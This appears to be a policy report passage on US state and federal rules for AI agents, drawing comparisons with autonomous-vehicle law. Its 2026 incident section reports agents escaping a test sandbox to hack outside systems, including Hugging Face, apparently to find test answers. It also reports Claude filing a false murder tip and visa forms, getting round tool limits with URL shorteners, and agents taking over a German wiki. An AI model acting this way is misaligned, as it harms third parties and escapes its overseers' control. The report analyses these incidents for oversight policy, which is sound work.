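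AI companies had recently disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites. Around October 1, Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had helped defeat the moratorium, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators liable under civil and criminal law for hacking by agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Under Hawley's plan, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

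Based on the features reported so far, neither proposal would generally override state law. A registry, a fiduciary duty or a new kind of liability would add a federal rule, but states could keep their own rules unless Congress expressly preempted them or they conflicted with the federal one.

A conflict is easiest to imagine under the Hawley and Murphy bill. Suppose an agent shuts down a hospital's computers because its developer was careless but not reckless. The hospital might have a state negligence claim, which requires only carelessness. The developer could argue that Congress chose recklessness as the right standard and that the state claim would interfere with that choice. Honda won with a similar argument about airbags in *Geier*. Senators who want to keep state claims would therefore be wise to say explicitly that states may set a lower threshold for liability.

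Claims under state law could matter a lot. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that state tort law can adapt to AI agents, but that criminal law often requires proof of intent, a standard written for people. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). On November 19, Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a floor, which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law and override weaker ones. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn had proposed a federal floor earlier in 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*, so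 the idea has come from both parties.

Under Trahan's plan, Illinois could presumably keep its yearly audit and add to it. Federal car safety standards, by contrast, displace state standards, including stricter ones.

Deciding which law protects people more could be difficult. California gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents, but only 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline, as New York and Illinois do, California's law would be stricter in an emergency and looser otherwise. Congress would need to specify whether judges should compare each deadline separately, keeping the 24-hour rule and discarding the 15-day one, or judge the California law as a whole.

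A floor also gives companies less of what they want from a federal law. In July, Trahan said her bill would give developers "a single, clear national standard", but with a floor they would still have to follow the strictest state's law. That may lose the bill Republican votes, which it will probably still need because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto any that pass. Jung's argument in June that preemption requires a bipartisan compromise still holds under a Democratic Congress.

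The White House is relying on promises. AI executives signed an accord there on September 29 that calls for "layers of controls and audits", and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

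These companies may therefore have auditors a year before Illinois starts requiring audits. But a voluntary accord with the president cannot preempt Illinois's law, so the state could still penalize a company that dropped its auditor in 2028 and failed to get an audit.

### Whether the threats changed what states did

Colorado is the best evidence that federal pressure can make a state retreat. Its attorney general paused enforcement the day the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit, and its governor signed a weaker law 20 days later. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) describes the replacement bill as an attempt to address the concerns raised by xAI and the federal government. However, Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original act in 2025, before Trump signed his order, and the governor had pressed for changes. The lawsuit may have affected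 the timing and terms of a retreat that had already begun.

Other states passed laws despite the threats. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in the same month as the executive order. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier law on July 6, a month after Obernolte and Trahan proposed to displace it. Supporters of the Illinois law had wanted the states to set a national standard themselves, which suggests that the prospect of federal action encouraged some of these supporters. It is harder to show that the threat hurried either law, since New York's legislature had passed its bill months before the order.

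There is also no sign that states have generally stopped passing AI laws. By Brennen's count, well over half of both Republican-controlled and Democratic-controlled states had passed at least one in 2026 by July. Many Republican legislators supported rules for chatbots, although they might have been expected to follow Trump most closely.

The threats may have influenced which subjects states chose, as Brennen suggested about the order's exception for child safety. Companion chatbot laws spread quickly in 2026, while only Illinois passed a full frontier law, which the exception would not protect. This difference could also reflect parents' support for chatbot laws and the fact that few states are home to a frontier developer. Industry groups also pressured legislators. One political group funded by the AI industry made Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, its main target in the 2026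 elections.

Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination are a useful check on this explanation. They did badly in 2026, when the federal government was challenging Colorado's version in court, but they had also done badly in early 2025, when no state copied Colorado, before there was an executive order or lawsuit to fear.

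## Where autonomous vehicles predict AI agent rules and where they do not

No federal measure has yet displaced a state AI law, so the states will probably keep writing the rules for AI agents, as Mallinson and colleagues predicted in 2023 from the history of AV law. That history is a less certain guide to which rules will spread, because several features of cars and the companies that run them shaped AV law, and agents share only some of these features.

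| Feature of AVs | Do agents share it? | Likely effect on agent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Physical presence in one state | No | Neighbouring states matter less |
| A gate the state already controls | Only in licensed trades | Few general permits |
| One task with a human benchmark | Only use by use | Less learning from results |
| Visible, countable harm | Partly | Scandals matter more than statistics |
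| A few large operators | Developers yes, users no | Laws on developers spread more easily |
| An agency with relevant experience | Rarely | Attorneys general and courts enforce |
| Organised workers who stand to lose | In some occupations | Restrictions come trade by trade |
| A company can leave | It rarely needs to | Less competition, except over company law |

### Agents need no law to let them in

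AVs need roads, and states control who may use them. When Uber refused to get a testing permit in 2016, California revoked the registrations of its cars, a power the state had long before anyone built an AV. But an AI agent that does bookkeeping might run on a server in Virginia for a firm in Ohio and pay a supplier in Oregon without being registered in any of those states, so none of them would have a registration to revoke.

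Google and its successors asked legislatures to declare driverless cars legal, which is a large part of why permissive AV laws spread faster than strict ones. Developers of AI agents have little reason to ask for such laws, because an agent is in effect allowed wherever the legislature has done nothing, and they can sell it in all fifty states on the day it is ready. The push for laws on agents therefore has to come from something else, such as a scandal, a campaign, or a company that wants protection from lawsuits.

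Licensed work is the main exception. Doctronic needed Utah's agreement before its AI could renew prescriptions, because state law reserves that job for professionals. States similarly restrict who can work in law, insurance and many other trades. They can also refuse to let AI in, as Illinois did in 2025 when it barred companies from using AI to provide therapy. In these trades a company has the same reason to lobby for permission that Google had in Nevada, and the AV comparison works best there.

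### Results are harder to measure

Waymo's cars and human drivers do the same job on the same streets, so researchers can compare their crashes per million miles. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) doubt that other regulators can learn much from this. Rules for self-driving vehicles rely on testing and certification designed for driving, while companies can adapt an agent to almost any task.

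A state could still test agents one use at a time. It might compare the errors an agent and a group of clerks make in paying 10,000 invoices. But legislators could not tell from a good result whether the same agent should negotiate leases.

Harm from AI agents is also harder to count than harm from autonomous vehicles. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a police report. According to *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, the harm an agent does can be difficult to identify, trace to anyone responsible, and prove preventable. Someone who loses a job opportunity may never learn that an agent was involved. Other harms, such as a wrong purchase or a scam call, are concrete.

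Legislators who copied AV laws in 2012 had almost no results to study, and those who copy agent laws may have even fewer. With so little evidence, states are more likely to imitate each other's laws than to learn from their effects. They could improve on this by requiring records of what agents do. An agent can log every step it takes, so a state that collected logs after serious incidents might learn more about them than it does about crashes from police reports.

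### Many users and few regulators

Only a few dozen companies test AVs in California, and a robotaxi company typically runs software it wrote itself. AI agents involve more parties. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which a developer trains the model, one or more other companies adapt it, a user uses it, and somebody else is affected. The developer knows the model's weaknesses and the user knows how it will be used, but neither knows both. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the European Union's AI Act is poorly suited to responsibility divided in this way.

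Frontier developer laws avoid much of the difficulty because, like AV laws, they apply to only a handful of companies. This may help explain why New York and Illinois could adopt California's terms with few changes. A law covering everyone who uses agents would apply even to small shops. Colorado's original act covered both developers and users, and no other state copied it.

States also lack an obvious regulator for AI agents. Nevada's DMV knew little about self-driving software in 2011, but it already had staff, records and authority over vehicles. California's DMV has since had more than a decade of practice. Gardhouse and colleagues report that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to supervise agents, even in Europe, where the AI Act created a dedicated office. An American state can avoid most of that expense by letting its attorney general or injured people sue.

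### Who resists and who can leave

Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) compare how people interact with AVs and with agents in *Relational Archetypes*. They point out that an AV can assist its passenger while competing with a taxi driver, just as a coding agent can assist a manager while competing with junior developers.

Truck drivers have more political strength, though, than the workers whose jobs AI agents may take over. Truck drivers have a powerful union and one simple demand, a human in every cab. The other workers are spread across customer service, bookkeeping, programming and many other jobs, often without a union, so they are unlikely to unite behind one bill. Licensed professions are better placed to win restrictions on agents, because they can ask a legislature to defend existing limits on who may do their work.

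Threatening to leave a state is less useful to AI companies than to autonomous vehicle companies. Uber escaped California's testing rules by trucking its cars to Arizona, but an AI company that moves to Arizona must still obey Ohio's consumer law when it sells to people in Ohio. It could threaten to stop selling in a state, which a small state might take seriously but a large one probably would not. This should weaken competition between states over rules that protect customers. Company law is different because the internal affairs rule lets a firm incorporated in Delaware follow Delaware's company law wherever it operates.

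### Levels of autonomy for agents

Legislators could use the SAE levels to define which autonomous vehicles a law covered, and this shared vocabulary made the laws easier to copy. Several researchers have proposed similar scales for AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels as proof that regulation can be based on such a scale.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stay closest to the original scale, with six levels from A.0 to A.5. At A.2 a person must stay engaged and be ready to take over, and at A.4 the agent can do everything by itself in certain circumstances. Carmakers treat the top level, a car that drives itself everywhere, as an engineering goal, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable for an agent unless developers have aligned it robustly and tightly limited what it can do.

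Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Suppose a user wants a report on how AI has affected the economy. At level 1 she does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 4 the agent does the research and stops only when it needs something like a password or her approval. At level 5 she can only watch it work or shut it off.

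On this view, the level is a design choice, since a developer can build the same model into an agent at any of the five levels. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test each agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The body could run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then add human involvement step by step until the agent succeeds often enough. One weakness of this test is that it could give an incompetent agent and a cautious one the same level, because both may need a lot of help.

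The certificate would be the closest equivalent to a California AV permit. The developer would have to renew it whenever the model, the tools or the setting changed, although minor updates could go through faster. Renewal could be a heavy burden for developers whose software changes every week.

Interface divides liability using its own five levels of agent autonomy. It starts from British law, which protects the person in an AV from liability for how the vehicle drives itself. Users would bear most of the responsibility for agents at the lower levels, and developers would take on more at levels 4 and 5. Interface acknowledges that users who expect to escape liability might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly. It also notes that Britain requires official authorisation for AVs, while nobody authorises agents.

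Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) argue in *Separating Capability from Permission* that scales like SAE's mix up what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. They rate each agent separately on the two. An agent's technical ability sets a ceiling, and the company decides how much freedom to allow beneath it, depending partly on whether mistakes can be undone. A coding agent's changes can usually be undone, but commands to a chemical plant can't.

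AV law already separates a car's level of automation from its permission to use particular roads. When California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the cars were still Level 4. The objection therefore applies mainly to a state that copied the levels without adopting anything like the permits.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) rejects levels altogether as a "fallacy" and argues that regulators should instead audit the developer's decisions about which functions an agent may call and what limits apply to it. Rules based on levels would also be easier to avoid than rules about particular actions, such as spending more than $1,000 or deleting records. Uber claimed in 2016 that its cars were not autonomous because a person was monitoring them, and an agent's developer could make a similar claim by adding an approval button that users press without reading.

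Some AV concepts also need to change to fit software. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) replaces the minimal risk condition, in which an AV in trouble stops safely, with a return to an earlier stable state. That works for a database with a backup, but a company may not be able to recall a payment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several competing scales of autonomy, so states have no obvious one to copy.

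### How far a state's law can reach

A state's AV law governs its own roads, but its rules for AI agents can easily affect business in other states. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not obstruct such commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Most of the ban's cost would fall on farms in other states. The producers admitted that the law treated Californian and outside farms alike but gave two reasons for striking it down.

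First, they argued for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce in other states. NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) explains that all nine justices rejected this rule. The Court found that its older cases on milk, liquor and beer prices had been about states protecting their own businesses.

The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case under which even a neutral law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost this argument five to four, and the majority disagreed about why. Justices Gorsuch and Thomas thought that judges could not weigh farmers' costs against the treatment of pigs, and that the producers had not shown a substantial burden anyway. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan agreed only that the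 producers had not shown a substantial burden. Justice Barrett thought the burden could well be substantial, but that nobody could compare it with a moral benefit.

Under Barrett's reasoning, a state that restricts agents to protect children could defend its law much as California defended its pork rule. A law that restricts them only to save shoppers money would be easier to challenge, because a court can compare a benefit in dollars with the cost to companies.

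*Ross* also left in place a limit on laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state. In June 2025 a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, relied on this limit to stop Minnesota from applying its law against drug price-gouging to certain manufacturers in other states, according to the O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing*. Another appeals court struck down a similar Maryland law in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices*.

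Suppose Ohio required agents to get a person's approval before spending more than $500. If the rule covered only agents that companies sell to people in Ohio, it would resemble California's pork law and would probably survive. If it also covered a Texan's agent buying from a shop in Oregon, it would probably fail. A rule on how developers train any model they offer in Ohio falls between these two cases. It would affect customers everywhere, because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Ohio, but the pork law also affected farms in other states.

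Companies can follow different rules for customers in different states. In the early days of the web, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material partly because publishers could not tell where their readers were. The Harvard Law Review essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that this reasoning is out of date, since online services can now locate users and change features state by state, and that a patchwork of AI laws is not unconstitutional merely because the laws differ. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* similarly argues that the validity of state internet laws depends partly on whether services can reliably locate their users. Both arguments are stronger for rules on spending limits and disclosures than for rules on training.

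Frazier (2026), by contrast, argues in *The Obstruction Doctrine* that state laws offend the spirit of the Constitution when they close off national markets, divide up a subject that needs one national rule, or impede sustained federal initiatives. He draws partly on old railroad cases. The Supreme Court has struck down state transport rules for such reasons, including a 1959 decision against an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks when Arkansas required straight ones. These precedents may threaten conflicting state rules for autonomous trucks more than those for agents, because a company can change an agent's settings for each state but cannot refit a truck at every border.

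Courts have not settled the interstate commerce question for AI. In September 2026 a federal judge denied xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The company had also failed to get an injunction against California's law on disclosing training data, and its appeal was pending in July (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The reported arguments focused on the public interest in those laws, so the cases are weak evidence about interstate commerce.

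### Two earlier laws about software and data

States have regulated companies that operate across their borders before, with different results. In 2002, California passed the first general data breach notification law, which required businesses to tell Californians when someone had obtained their unencrypted personal data. In early 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that criminals had obtained its records. At first it notified only Californians, the only people it was legally required to tell. Other states began passing similar laws within months. Alabama became the last state to do so in 2018, and Congress has still not passed a general breach notification law.

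The breach notification rule was simple, needed no new agency and cost little more to follow in twenty states than in ten. The ChoicePoint case also showed people in other states that they lacked this protection. A rule requiring companies to tell people when an agent has lost their money could spread the same way. Breach laws probably already apply when an agent leaks customer records.

Consumer privacy laws spread differently. California passed a broad one in 2018, and its voters created a privacy agency two years later. Virginia passed a weaker law in 2021, adapted from a bill that had failed in Washington State. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and companies had 30 days to fix a violation before the state could sue. By the end of 2024, about eighteen states besides California had comprehensive privacy laws, and most were closer to Virginia's. Some later laws were stricter,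 notably Maryland's, but no other state created an agency like California's.

AV law followed a similar path. Many states allowed driverless cars, but few adopted California's permit requirements. In both cases California acted early and kept its strict rules, while most other states chose rules that were easier for companies to accept and cost governments less to run. Breach notification was the exception because the strict version already cost little.

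### Five predictions for 2028

These predictions are this report's own inferences, and the confidence levels are rough judgements. The predictions run to the end of 2028 and assume that Congress does not override the relevant state laws.

1. At least four states, including California, will stop companies from defending a lawsuit by blaming an AI's autonomy, and no state will require a permit for general-purpose agents. Courts can apply a liability rule at once, while a permit needs an agency and a gate. Confidence is about 60 percent. Fewer than four such liability laws, or a single general permit law, would refute this.

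2. At least three states will have approved particular AI systems to do work that normally requires a professional licence, as Utah has done. Companies need permission for this work, and states already control it. Confidence is about 65 percent, and a count below three would refute the prediction.

3. If five or more states pass laws on how businesses use agents, most of those laws will leave enforcement to the attorney general, as Virginia's privacy law does. Legislators will find it easier to pass a version that companies can accept. Confidence is only about 65 percent, because California's companion chatbot law does let injured users sue. The prediction fails if five states act and at least half of them let individuals sue.

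4. At least two more states will pass full frontier developer laws, and Democrats will control most of the states that do. A shared text makes these laws cheap to copy, and since 2000 states have increasingly followed others under the same party. Confidence is about 60 percent. Fewer than two new laws would refute this, as would a group of adopters in which Democratic states were not a majority.

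5. If Delaware creates its AI-run company in 2027, at least one other state will pass a similar law by the end of 2028. Company law is the area where a state can win business without anyone moving, so rivals have the most reason to respond. Confidence is about 55 percent, since most legislatures would have only one session in which to act. If Delaware goes ahead and no state follows by then, the prediction is wrong.

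## What this spread would mean for the safety of AI agents

If those predictions hold, by the end of 2028 at least five states will have frontier developer laws, several will have liability rules, and no state will check a general-purpose agent before a company uses it. How well the law protects someone from an agent will depend partly on where that person lives and which companies built and ran the agent. Several incidents in 2026 suggest where this mix of laws would help and fail.

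### What agents did in 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a cybersecurity test. It used an unknown flaw in the test environment to reach the internet. Over five days the agent broke into several outside computers and then into Hugging Face, an AI software company, apparently looking for the answers to the test (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

The same month, Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police later found the tip marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia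 police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

Anthropic's agents also sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, after practice environments failed to load, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or access token, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

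Outsiders discovered another incident. On September 4, a group called Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board, leaving about 18,000 posts. OpenAI then confirmed it (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

| Incident | How it came to light | Did California's frontier law require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it | Arguably |
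| False murder tip | Anthropic told police after 81 days | Apparently not |
| Visa applications | Anthropic's October report | Apparently not |
| Posts on a German wiki | Outside researchers | Apparently not |

California had the only frontier developer law in force when the Hugging Face break-in happened. The law's duty to report a loss of control did not apply, because nobody died or was injured. Its separate duty to report models that deceive their developers might apply, depending on whether escaping from a test counts as deception.

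Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law. It is a crime there to knowingly give police false information, but that does not clearly create a duty to report. So no state law clearly required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police anything. A report under California's law would have gone to that state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the police.

### Escaping a law without leaving the state

There is no sign that weak state law influenced where OpenAI or Anthropic ran these tests. A developer that does business in California probably couldn't escape the state's frontier law by moving its test servers to Nevada, though it can still not be covered by the law without moving them.

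One way is to use a smaller model. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above California's threshold of 10^26 calculations as of May 2026, none of them Anthropic's. Companies rarely publish these figures, so other models may exceed the threshold, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which was capable of sending false information to the police, could well fall below it.

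Another way is to use a contractor. In an earlier Anthropic incident, an outside company's misconfigured test environment allowed internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). California and New York impose their frontier duties only on developers, so a testing contractor has none of its own.

Delaware's proposed AI-run companies would add a third gap by putting an agent's debts in a separate company. Legislators could close the first two by regulating the activity. For example, a law could cover any test in which an agent can reach real websites, regardless of the model's size or who runs the test.

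### California's gaps spread with its rules

A large developer can write one safety framework for every state, so people in Pennsylvania benefit somewhat from California's law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

But states that copy California's text also copy its omissions. CSIS reports that New York, Illinois and a pending Massachusetts bill all adopted California's threshold of 50 deaths for a catastrophe, and none of the 2026 incidents came near it.

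The laws that passed are also the milder ones. California's vetoed bill of 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. Legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluations from their bills before the bills became law. CSIS concludes that the successful laws match what companies already do. Such a law can keep a careful company from lowering its standards later, but it does less to fix practices that were already too weak, such as test environments that agents can escape.

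Illinois kept its outside audits, which start in 2028. If an auditor there finds a weak safeguard, the weakness probably affects every state, because the developer uses the same model everywhere. Illinois could therefore raise standards nationally even if no other state copies the audit.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

A 15-day deadline counted from July 18 would have expired on August 2, and a 72-hour deadline on July 21. But California counts its 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one still has 15 days to report it. Requiring developers to keep and regularly check records of what their agents do on real websites would probably help more than a shorter deadline.

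The deadlines also differ. CSIS finds that New York, like California, requires notice within 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger, while a Michigan bill would let developers decide whether and how to report. Its analysis ended before Illinois's governor signed that state's law, and it gives Illinois the same deadlines as California instead of 72 hours. Different definitions are a worse problem than different deadlines. A company can meet the shortest deadline, but nobody can add up the reports if each state counts different events.

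The European Union's code of practice covers more kinds of incident. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would fit the first category, and no one would have to show deception or injury, although the code might not apply to a model still in testing.

On September 4, AI policy leaders from the California, Illinois and New York legislatures proposed a common standard called the "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (Mills 2026, *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing*). Under it, developers and policymakers would negotiate a shared pace of development, outside experts would verify that companies kept to it, and companies would report "misalignment incidents" in a standard way. According to Mills, the legislators' argument centres on the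 Hugging Face break-in.

The leading developers had already adopted the word "pacing" in a joint letter, so the legislators' main addition was outside verification. The legislators' statement has no legal force, and Mills notes that states currently lack the authority to impose a pace. A reporting standard is more realistic. The three states already share most of their definitions, so they could agree on a single reporting form that covers near misses as well as injuries.

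In October, the president's AI task force told companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional". It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) connects the demand with Anthropic's incidents, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) identifies the visa applications as the trigger. However, no federal statute imposes a general duty to report such behaviour, so it is unclear what penalty a company would face if it did not report.

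Victims can also report. In November the task force discussed getting critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks, though the law that existing information-sharing relies on was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Employees are a third source. California protects those who report dangers, but New York removed similar protection from its bill.

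### State borders do not contain an agent

California's suspension of Cruise kept driverless cars off particular roads, but AI agents can act far from where they are run. Agents being tested at two San Francisco companies reached a police site in Philadelphia, the State Department and a wiki in Germany. A strict law in one state can't keep out an agent run in another. A fault in a widely used model also appears in all fifty states at once, and only its developer can fix it everywhere. Anthropic paused some training after earlier incidents, Axios reports.

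States can still learn from different rules, but frontier laws are poor experiments. The same few developers follow much the same practices everywhere, so researchers can't compare developers' safety in Illinois with their safety in Indiana.

Laws on the use of agents make better experiments. In late August, for example, California's legislature passed a bill that would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. If such a rule took effect, researchers could compare wrongful dismissal claims in California and Texas before and after. If it worked badly, the damage would mostly stay in California, and legislators could repeal the rule.

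### An injury in Ohio

Suppose a developer in California trains a model, and a Texas firm builds it into an agent that manages household heating. The firm sells the service through a Delaware limited liability company (LLC) that it owns. One January night the agent turns off the heating in a house in Columbus, Ohio, because its data wrongly show that the house is empty. The subscriber's father is staying there and is hospitalized with hypothermia.

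He can sue in Ohio. The LLC sold its service there and the injury happened there, so an Ohio court would probably hear the case and apply Ohio's negligence law. He did not agree to arbitration, though his daughter may have when she subscribed. The LLC's liability shield would generally protect the Texas firm from the LLC's debts, but not from a claim that the firm itself designed the agent carelessly.

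A claim against the developer would be harder. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product under product liability law. Reed and colleagues observe that responsibility for a machine's failure also usually depends on what a company could foresee and what precautions it took. The developer may not have known that its model would control anyone's heating, and the Texas firm may not have known about a weakness that the developer kept confidential. California bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but that would help the claimant only if the court applied California law.

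| | Investigate | Sue | Stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The injured man | Only by getting documents through a lawsuit | Yes, in Ohio | Could ask a court |
| Ohio's attorney general | Yes, under consumer law | Yes | Through a court, for Ohio customers |
| Texas's attorney general | Possibly, under consumer law | Possibly | Through a court, against the Texas firm |
| California's attorney general | Only the developer's frontier duties | Only for breaches of those duties | No |
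| Delaware's attorney general | The LLC, for abuse of its legal form | Yes, on the same ground | Could have the LLC dissolved, but not the agent stopped |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes, for unfair or deceptive practices | Yes | By order or through a court, nationwide |

Paul Ohm, the law professor who favoured strict liability, also pointed senators to the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices, according to Roll Call. But none of these officials would have to investigate, and none could halt the agent overnight. The Texas firm would have no clear duty to warn its other customers. California would expect a report only if the event counted as losing control of a frontier model. That is doubtful, because the agent used the thermostat as the firm had allowed.

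Delaware's proposed power to suspend AI-run companies could help the injured man only if the owner was breaking the law, because the power otherwise protects only Delaware's residents. A U.S. House bill introduced after the Hugging Face break-in would let the federal government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), but a heating agent may never seem dangerous enough for the government to act.

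### When liability comes too late

Lawsuits can still teach the Texas firm to be careful. Suppose its agent wrongly turns off the heating 100 times a year, each shutoff costs $50,000 in damages, and a human check costing $1 million a year would prevent them all. If the victims sue and win, the firm owes $5 million a year, so it will pay for the check. Other firms will hear about the cases and do the same.

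This stops working for very large harms. Suppose instead that a firm worth $50 million runs an agent with a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and that the same $1 million check would prevent it. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so the check is well worth its cost. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $500,000 and skipping the check is cheaper. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem, but only up to the limit of the policy.

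Some harms also can't be undone with money. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event doesn't manage the risks of autonomous AI effectively. Gardhouse and colleagues find that regulators who check only occasionally lack the tools to intervene in what an agent does. The agent that reached Hugging Face had five days, and California allows more time than that for most reports.

Stopping severe harm therefore requires checks before an agent gets access to real systems. In a September reassessment of its earlier incidents, Anthropic altered the record of one test to include stronger signs that the systems under attack were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking them, even though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely. The company considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but the result is still a reason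 not to rely on a model to notice when a test has become real.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended that Congress require evaluations during development and internal use. Roll Call reports that he also wanted companies to preserve agents' written reasoning. These records would help investigators, although Reed and colleagues caution that a model's explanation of its reasoning may not be true.

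### A federal floor, a federal ceiling or different state laws

Philadelphia's experience is a good argument for minimum federal duties, since its police depended on Anthropic's willingness to tell them about the tip. In September, 23 states urged Congress to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). Arizona's attorney general joined the call, although her state had once attracted Uber by promising fewer rules. The best objection is that the largest developers already follow California's rules, so federal duties copied from those rules would change little, and companies would still have to follow stricter state laws. To improve safety, the federal duties would have to cover incidents that state laws miss, such as unauthorised actions on real systems.

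A federal ceiling would stop states from going further than Congress. Thierer argues in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that a patchwork of state laws would be costly and would hurt the United States in its competition with China, and that legislators in California and New York should not set policy for the whole country. National rules could also improve safety, because one agency could hire scarce experts, receive every report and suspend a model nationwide. But Congress could also create that agency under a federal floor, which states could exceed, while a ceiling would extend any mistake by Congress to the whole country. Congress has failed for nine years to pass an AV safety law. If it were as slow to correct a weak AI law, no state could fill the gap in the meantime.

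One argument for letting state laws differ is that states act when Congress doesn't. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, calls them "regulators of first resort" for new technology. CSIS says state experiments can and should inform a federal law. The best reply is that agents from the state with the weakest rules reach people in every state, and may cause irreversible harm before anyone learns from the experiment.

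That reply is strong for severe harms but much weaker for ordinary ones. Ohio and Texas can safely set different limits on how much an agent may spend without a person's approval, because courts can order compensation for most mistakes and each state can see how the other's rule works. Having different rules is unsafe when agents can break into other companies' computers, because an agent tested under the weaker rule could attack computers in both states.
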